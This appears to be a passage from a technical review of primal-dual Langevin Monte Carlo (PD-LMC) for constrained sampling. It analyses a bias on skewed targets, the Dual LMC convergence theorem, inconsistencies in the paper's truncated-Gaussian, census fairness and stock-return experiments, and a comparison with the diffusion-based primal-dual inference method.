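A simple target breaks this condition. Let $f(x)=x^2/2$ for negative $x$ and $f(x)=x^2$ for positive $x$, and require the mean to equal the target's own mean, about $-0.234$. Then $\mu^\star=\pi$ and the optimal multiplier is zero. The potential is strongly convex with a continuous gradient, as the theorem requires, but the third central moment is about $-0.171$. The process behaves like a damped spring driven by noise, and a standard energy argument shows that it has a stationary law with finite moments of every order. Plain LMC samples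 this target correctly, up to its usual small bias, but adding a requirement that the target already meets makes PD-LMC converge to a different distribution, however small the step. The smooth potential $x^2/2+x^4/4$ with a required mean of 1 also fails the condition, since its third central moment is about $-0.08$.

How much does this matter? Suppose the target is nearly Gaussian with variance $1/a$, and the multiplier's step is $s$ times the sampler's. To first order in the skew, the same equations give samples whose third central moment is

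$$\frac{2a^2}{2a^2+s}$$

of the correct value. With unit variance and equal steps that is two thirds. With a multiplier 100 times slower it is 99.5%. Narrow distributions suffer little: in the stock-market experiment the multipliers move six times faster than the samples, but the average returns have standard deviations of 0.12 or less, and the formula, applied to each stock separately, puts the loss below 0.1%.

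### What the error leaves standing

The required average itself is safe as long as the multipliers stay bounded. Adding up their updates, as before, gives for each inequality

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb E\big[g_i(x_k)\big]\le\frac{\mathbb E[\lambda_{i,K}]}{\eta K}.$$

This needs no convexity and no knowledge of how the samples are distributed. In the skewed example the samples have the right mean and the wrong shape. (A cap on the multipliers, the remedy for the bounds above, can spoil this argument, because a capped multiplier no longer adds up every violation.)

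Theorem 3.3 also holds for exact averages. This improves on Liu and colleagues, who proved convergence only in continuous time. But Chamon and colleagues also use the theorem to argue that averaging over several chains is unnecessary, which doesn't follow for skewed targets. People who simulate molecules tilt distributions in the same way to match laboratory measurements, and some run many copies of the molecule and steer their average. *Using the Maximum Entropy Principle to Combine Simulations and Solution Experiments* (2018) explains that this average fluctuates less as the number of copies grows. The steering force then becomes constant in time, and the distribution takes the correct tilted form.

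Slowing the multiplier is the other remedy. De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient stochastic optimisation by unadjusted Langevin Monte Carlo*, had analysed a very similar scheme, in which one Langevin chain keeps running while the parameters of its target change. Their proof conditions on all past samples as well as the past parameters, which avoids the error. Their first theorem requires

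$$\sum_n\frac{\delta_{n+1}}{m_n\gamma_n}<\infty,$$

where $\delta_n$ is the parameter step, $\gamma_n$ the sampler step and $m_n$ the number of samples per update. In PD-LMC this ratio is about 1 at every iteration, so the sum is infinite. De Bortoli and colleagues treat a fixed number of samples per update separately, under stronger conditions. In one of their experiments with a single sample per update, the parameter step is about 1,500 times smaller than the sampler's by the end of the run.

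A proof of this kind can also work if the constraint estimate is unbiased given the current multiplier, which *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026) assumes. A chain that carries its position over from earlier multipliers doesn't meet this condition, but one that restarts after every multiplier update comes close if it runs for long enough.

### Dual LMC and non-convex requirements

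Dual LMC, Algorithm 2 of Chamon and colleagues, uses such fresh starts, though they introduced it to avoid assuming convexity. At each round it draws a new starting point, runs $N$ Langevin steps with the multipliers held fixed, and uses the final position to update the multipliers. The new chain depends on the past only through the current multipliers, so the error in the proof of Theorem 3.3 does not arise.

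In place of convexity, the analysis assumes a log-Sobolev inequality (LSI). The tilted distribution $\mu_\lambda$ satisfies one with constant $\sigma>0$ if every distribution $\zeta$ obeys

$$2\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}(\zeta\|\mu_\lambda)\le\mathbb E_\zeta\Big[\big\|\nabla\log\tfrac{\zeta}{\mu_\lambda}\big\|^2\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which the Langevin diffusion reduces the KL divergence, so the inequality guarantees that the divergence shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\sigma t}$. Strongly convex potentials satisfy it, as do many potentials with several local minima, though with a smaller $\sigma$. Chamon and colleagues do not extend PD-LMC to this setting, because the corresponding condition in ordinary optimisation is too weak for simultaneous descent and ascent when the objective is linear in the multipliers, as the Lagrangian is.

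Theorem 3.6 covers only inequality constraints. It assumes that $f$ and $g$ have gradients with Lipschitz constant $M$, and that $g$ has a mean square of at most $G^2$ under every distribution, which means $|g|\le G$ everywhere. A convex function with such a bound is constant, so only constant inequality constraints can fall under both theorems. Neither theorem covers the stock-market problem, because it has equality constraints and a non-convex potential.

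Given an accuracy $\epsilon\le\eta G^2<1$, the theorem sets the Langevin step and the number of steps per round in dimension $d$ to

$$\gamma\le\frac{\sigma\epsilon}{16\,dM^2},\qquad N\ge\frac{1}{\gamma\sigma}\log\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_0\|\mu_{\lambda_k})}{\epsilon}.$$

The average KL divergence from $\mu^\star$ over $K$ rounds is then at most

$$\epsilon+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}+\frac{2IB^2}{\eta K},$$

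where $I$ is the number of requirements and $B$ a constant that grows as the slack in Slater's condition shrinks.

The required $N$ can be very large. Even in one dimension with $\sigma=M=1$, an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 8,500 Langevin steps per multiplier update if the starting distribution is at a KL divergence of 1 from the tilt, while PD-LMC takes one step per update. Also, $\sigma$ is rarely near 1. If $f$ is strongly convex with constant 1 and $|g|\le1$, the only guarantee in the paper is $\sigma\ge e^{-2\lambda}$. Since $N$ grows as $1/\sigma^2$, at this bound a multiplier of 1 increases $N$ about 55-fold and a multiplier of 5 increases it about 500 million-fold.

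In the fairness test the multiplier is about 160, which makes the guaranteed $\sigma$ about $10^{-139}$, too small for the theorem to be of practical use. By this reckoning the computation required would be greater still, because the tilt also raises the Lipschitz constant of the gradient from $M$ to as much as $(1+\lambda)M$, which the theorem does not account for. The guarantee is for the worst case, and the actual tilted distribution may be much easier to sample. But the worst case can happen. A bounded $g$ with a large multiplier can split the distribution into two modes separated by a high barrier, and the time a Langevin chain needs to cross grows exponentially with the barrier's height. In any case, Chamon and colleagues ran the fairness test with PD-LMC, for which they have no theorem without convexity.

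Chamon, Karimi and Korba name two next steps. One is to strengthen the results to almost-sure guarantees, which would apply to a single run with probability one instead of to expectations over many runs. The other is to get faster rates, especially under the LSI, with proximal and extra-gradient methods. An extra-gradient method takes a trial step and then uses the gradient found there for the real step, which damps the spiralling of descent and ascent. PD-LMC with equal steps cannot have an almost-sure guarantee of reaching $\mu^\star$ on skewed targets like the one above. Such a guarantee would need a multiplier that slows down relative to the sampler.

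## What the experiments found

The theorems do not fully cover PD-LMC as people would run it, so much of the evidence for it comes from experiments. Chamon and colleagues report three, without repeat runs or error bars. In all three, the sampler moves the averages all or most of the way to their limits. It is harder to tell whether it also draws from the right distribution, partly because some of the published numbers conflict with each other or with the printed settings.

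### Truncated Gaussians

The first test samples from a standard normal distribution restricted to the interval from 1 to 3, with the small slack that Slater's condition needs. The true mean is 1.510. The test compares PD-LMC with projected LMC and mirror LMC, each run for five million iterations with a step size of 0.001. The first half of each run is burn-in.

The main text reports estimated means of 1.508 for PD-LMC, 1.488 for projected LMC and 1.470 for mirror LMC. A table in the appendix swaps the first two values, which makes projected LMC the most accurate. But according to the appendix's prose, as in the main text, PD-LMC does better than projected LMC, because projection piles up samples at the edge and lowers the mean.

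Calculating the expected means doesn't settle the matter. With a slack of 0.005, the exact constrained distribution has a mean of about 1.478, because roughly 6% of its mass lies outside the interval, nearly all of it below 1. A projected chain with this step size should have a mean of about 1.49. So 1.488 is plausible for either method, and 1.508 is surprisingly good for both. Chamon and colleagues report that only 2% of the PD-LMC samples fall outside the interval, a third of what the exact solution would give. Perhaps the run used a smaller slack than the printed one. They also report that samples fall outside less often as the algorithm runs, but with a fixed slack the share must level off above zero.

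The two-dimensional test is harder. The target is a Gaussian centred on (2, 2), and the samples must stay in the unit disc around the origin, which contains less than 2% of the Gaussian's mass. The true mean within the disc is (0.368, 0.368). Mirror LMC's estimate of (0.312, 0.418) is closer to it than PD-LMC's (0.446, 0.444), although PD-LMC's two coordinates are more nearly equal. PD-LMC leaves 1.8% of its samples outside the disc.

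Projected LMC does worst, with a mean of (0.611, 0.610) and almost 25% of its samples in a thin ring at the boundary that should hold 0.14%. Crowding at the boundary can't explain that mean, because each coordinate would average only about 0.56 even if every sample lay on the circle, spread along it in proportion to the target. Something else must have gone wrong in the baseline run, so it is weak evidence about projection as a method.

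The slack can't explain PD-LMC's error either, since the exact solution with the printed slack of 0.001 has a mean of about 0.376 in each coordinate. The settings are a more likely cause, because the multiplier's step size was 200 times the sampler's. The multiplier rose to around 250, while its value in the exact solution is about 38. At 250, a sample that lands just outside the disc is pushed back by half the disc's radius in one step, which is far larger than a small Langevin step.

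### Fair predictions from census data

The second experiment is closer to PD-LMC's intended use. The target is the posterior of the logistic regression for income, given 32,561 training records from the Adult census dataset and 62 features, counting the intercept. The constraints require the average predicted probabilities for men and for women each to be no more than 1 percentage point below the average for everyone. PD-LMC runs for 20,000 iterations, which takes about five seconds, and keeps the last 10,000.

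| Test data | Everyone | Men | Women | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded high earners | about 24% | 30.6% | 10.9% | |
| Positive predictions, ordinary posterior | 19.1% | 26.2% | 5% | 84% |
| Positive predictions, constrained posterior | 17.1% | 18.1% | 15.1% | 82% |

(The appendix prints 0.05% for women under the ordinary posterior, but only 5% fits the overall rate.)

The gap between men and women shrinks from 21 points to 3, as the women's rate rises by 10 points and the men's falls by 8. The loss of accuracy is larger than it looks, because predicting a low income for everyone would already be right about 76% of the time, and the requirement removes about a quarter of the model's improvement over that.

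On the test data, the women's rate is 2 points below the overall rate, twice the tolerance. Taken at face value, these figures mean the posterior did not meet the requirement on new data. This would not be surprising, since the algorithm enforces the requirement only on the training records, and Chamon and colleagues offer no guarantee for new ones.

However, the published rates may not be the quantity that the requirement limits. Chamon and colleagues describe them as average predicted probabilities, but they look like the share of people whom the model would classify as high earners, with a probability above one half. In a logistic regression with an intercept and a gender term, the average predicted probability for each group matches that group's recorded rate in the training data. Averaging over the posterior gives the same result, apart from a negligible effect of the prior. The ordinary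 posterior should therefore give women an average probability near 11%, but the published figure is 5%. If the published figures are classification rates, the 2-point gap concerns final decisions, and the paper doesn't report whether the average probabilities met their limit on either dataset.

The final multipliers are zero for men and about 160 for women. The ordinary posterior already meets the requirement for men, so all of the change comes from the requirement for women.

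The multiplier of 160 is harder to interpret. With the printed settings it could not have passed 100, because each of the 20,000 updates adds at most 0.005. The run must have used other settings or other units. Percentage points would fit, since a rough estimate from the size of the dataset puts the required multiplier in the low hundreds per point. If so, tightening the tolerance by one point would raise the KL divergence from the ordinary posterior by at least 160, which is a very large increase. Chamon and colleagues also conclude that small changes in the tolerance would change the outcomes substantially, and they confirm this by sampling again with other tolerances.

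They also compare the coefficients of the two posteriors. The constrained one reduces the advantage that the model gives to men and also changes the weights on education, occupation and age, which are correlated with gender.

The fairness requirement is not convex, so Theorem 3.3 would not cover this run even with exact averages. The experiments also do not resolve the concern about single-sample updates. In both this test and the one-dimensional Gaussian test, Chamon and colleagues tried averaging over 10, 100 and 1,000 samples per multiplier update. They found no benefit, and the running time of the fairness test rose from 5 seconds to 41 minutes. But they compared only the mean of the samples in the Gaussian test and the rates of positive predictions in the fairness test. Those rates depend closely on the quantity that the multiplier controls, which comes out right in the long run even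 when the rest of the distribution is wrong. A test of skew or of the tails would have been more informative.

### A stock market with higher returns

The third experiment uses requirements to study a counterfactual. The target is a posterior over the average daily returns of seven stocks and the covariance between them, based on five years of prices. Chamon and colleagues require every stock's average return to be exactly 20% higher than under the ordinary posterior, then examine the multipliers.

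Three of the seven multipliers, those for Tesla, Apple and Berkshire Hathaway, are essentially zero. Those for Nvidia and Eli Lilly are negative, which here means that the sampler has to push these returns up. Those for Johnson & Johnson and Google are positive, so the sampler has to hold these returns down, because under the model the other increases would otherwise raise them by more than 20%. This suggests that the requirements on Nvidia and Eli Lilly alone would produce nearly the same result, and a second run with only those two requirements supports this.

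| Average return (apparently % per day) | Ordinary posterior | All seven raised 20% | Only Nvidia and Eli Lilly raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Nvidia | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Apple | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Google | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Berkshire Hathaway | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Eli Lilly | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

This is the most convincing of the three experiments because the multipliers gave a prediction that could be tested in a separate run. It is also the easiest, because the posterior for the average returns is nearly Gaussian and the requirements are linear. The tilt therefore only shifts the distribution, and one could compute the shift from the covariance of ordinary posterior samples without running PD-LMC.

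The counterfactual is also mild, since the increases for Nvidia and Eli Lilly are each only about half a standard deviation of the posterior. Chamon and colleagues don't report the minimum KL divergence, their measure of implausibility, but it comes to roughly 0.3 or less based on the standard deviations in their table.

The estimates of the stocks' average returns are correlated, so if the true averages for Nvidia and Eli Lilly were higher than the data suggest, those of the other five probably would be too. Chamon, Karimi and Korba write that higher returns for these two stocks are enough to "drive up" the others, but the model contains no information about what causes what.

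### A test by another group

*Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* adapts PD-LMC's updates, but applies them to physical forecasting and optimal control problems with support constraints. A more direct test appears in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference*, by Samar Hadou, Yiğit Berkay Uslu and Chamon's earlier co-author Alejandro Ribeiro.

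They object that PD-LMC is slow to cross the barriers between separate modes because a Langevin chain takes small local steps. A diffusion model avoids these crossings. It starts from pure noise, where the modes have blurred into one, and removes the noise over a fixed number of steps. As the modes separate, samples settle into different ones.

Hadou and colleagues move the multiplier updates into this process and call the method primal-dual inference (PDI). At each step, a neural network uses the noisy samples and the current multiplier to estimate the direction towards more likely points under the matching tilt. PDI uses this estimate to predict what the samples would look like without noise, then averages the constraint over these predictions and updates the multiplier.

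The baseline they call PDL is PD-LMC. They run many chains in parallel for 500 steps, each with its own multiplier, and use the final positions. Their first comparison, reported in plots, uses a mixture of 12 Gaussians in 30 dimensions with ten linear constraints. All the constrained methods meet the constraints, but PDI reaches a better average objective and covers more of the modes. Most PD-LMC chains end up either in one particular mode or in the mode nearest their starting point.

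The objection is sound in principle, but this experiment is a poor test of it. Its chains ran for only 500 steps of size 0.001, which is hardly enough to leave the first mode, however easy the crossing. Chamon and colleagues ran theirs for between 20,000 and five million steps. The two methods also sample from different densities. According to the printed settings, PDI samples from the density raised to the 50th power, which concentrates the samples near the peaks, while PD-LMC's update has the usual amount of noise and samples from the density itself. PDI would therefore get a better average objective even if both methods worked perfectly.

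Another explanation, from Hadou and colleagues, is that PD-LMC enforces the requirements on every sample and so gives up good samples whose violations others could offset. PD-LMC doesn't do this when a chain runs for long enough, because each multiplier then responds to the average along its chain. But in these runs the multiplier's step is 10,000 times the sampler's, so the multiplier reacts to each violation almost at once, and the method may well behave as they describe.

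In one of their other two experiments, Chamon, Karimi and Korba allocate power among 200 pairs of radio transmitters and receivers that interfere with each other, and require each pair to average a data rate of at least 0.6. In the other, they build portfolios from 500 simulated assets under 521 requirements on risk, sector exposure and diversification.

| Method | Mean data rate | Minimum rates met | Portfolio return | Seconds per portfolio problem |
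|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirements | 2.957 | 85.6% | 0.199 | 37.9 |
| PD-LMC | 2.635 | 96.2% | 0.133 | 0.9 |
| PDI with trained network | 2.803 | 95.5% | 0.154 | 37.7 |
| PDI without training | 2.839 | 95.5% | 0.177 | 29.2 |

The radio problem is the fairer comparison because both methods sample at the same temperature. There, PDI with the trained network has a 6% higher mean rate, while PD-LMC meets slightly more of the minimum rates. In the portfolio problem, PD-LMC earns less but takes about a fortieth of the time that PDI takes with the trained network. It is better than PDI at keeping sector exposures below their upper limits but worse at keeping them above their lower limits. The untrained version of PDI again samples from a much sharper density, which helps its return. Nobody has yet reported how PD-LMC performs on these problems with forty times as many steps and a multiplier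 that changes more slowly.

PDI also has drawbacks. The usual version needs a trained network, which has 8.7 million parameters for the Gaussian mixture, and the untrained version replaces the network with noisy estimates at every step. In the theory, more steps alone do not remove the bias, because the predictions of noise-free samples, the denoising steps and the network all introduce errors. The output also doesn't quite match the tilt for any one multiplier. When Hadou and colleagues froze the multiplier at its final value, or at its average over the run, the samples violated the requirements more, and they conclude that PDI's samples behave like a mixture over the multipliers it passes through. That mixture may meet the requirements well, but it is not the constrained distribution $\mu^\star$.

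### Finding the multipliers during training

Earlier constrained diffusion models search for the multipliers during training. Khalafi and colleagues (2024, 2025) alternate between training the network for the current multipliers and updating the multipliers according to the violations that remain. Gutjahr and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to molecular design. The finished sampler is simple to use, but it can't correct a violation that appears during sampling or adjust to a new limit.

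Hadou and colleagues adapted this approach, dual training, to the radio problem, where every network of transmitters needs its own multipliers. At first it did worse than PDI for the users with the lowest rates, even when its multipliers were close to PDI's, because the neural network had trained on changing multipliers and did not fit the final ones. After 1,000 further rounds of training with the multipliers frozen, the best version reached a mean rate of 2.814 and a total violation of 1.19, compared with 2.803 and 1.25 for PDI.

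Dual training can match PDI's results, but it took more than ten times as many rounds of training. PDI also performed better when the minimum rate changed after training. PD-LMC can handle such changes too, and it needs no training, since a new limit only changes the constraint function in its updates. But it has to search for the multipliers again on every new problem, and its chain may be slow to move between modes.
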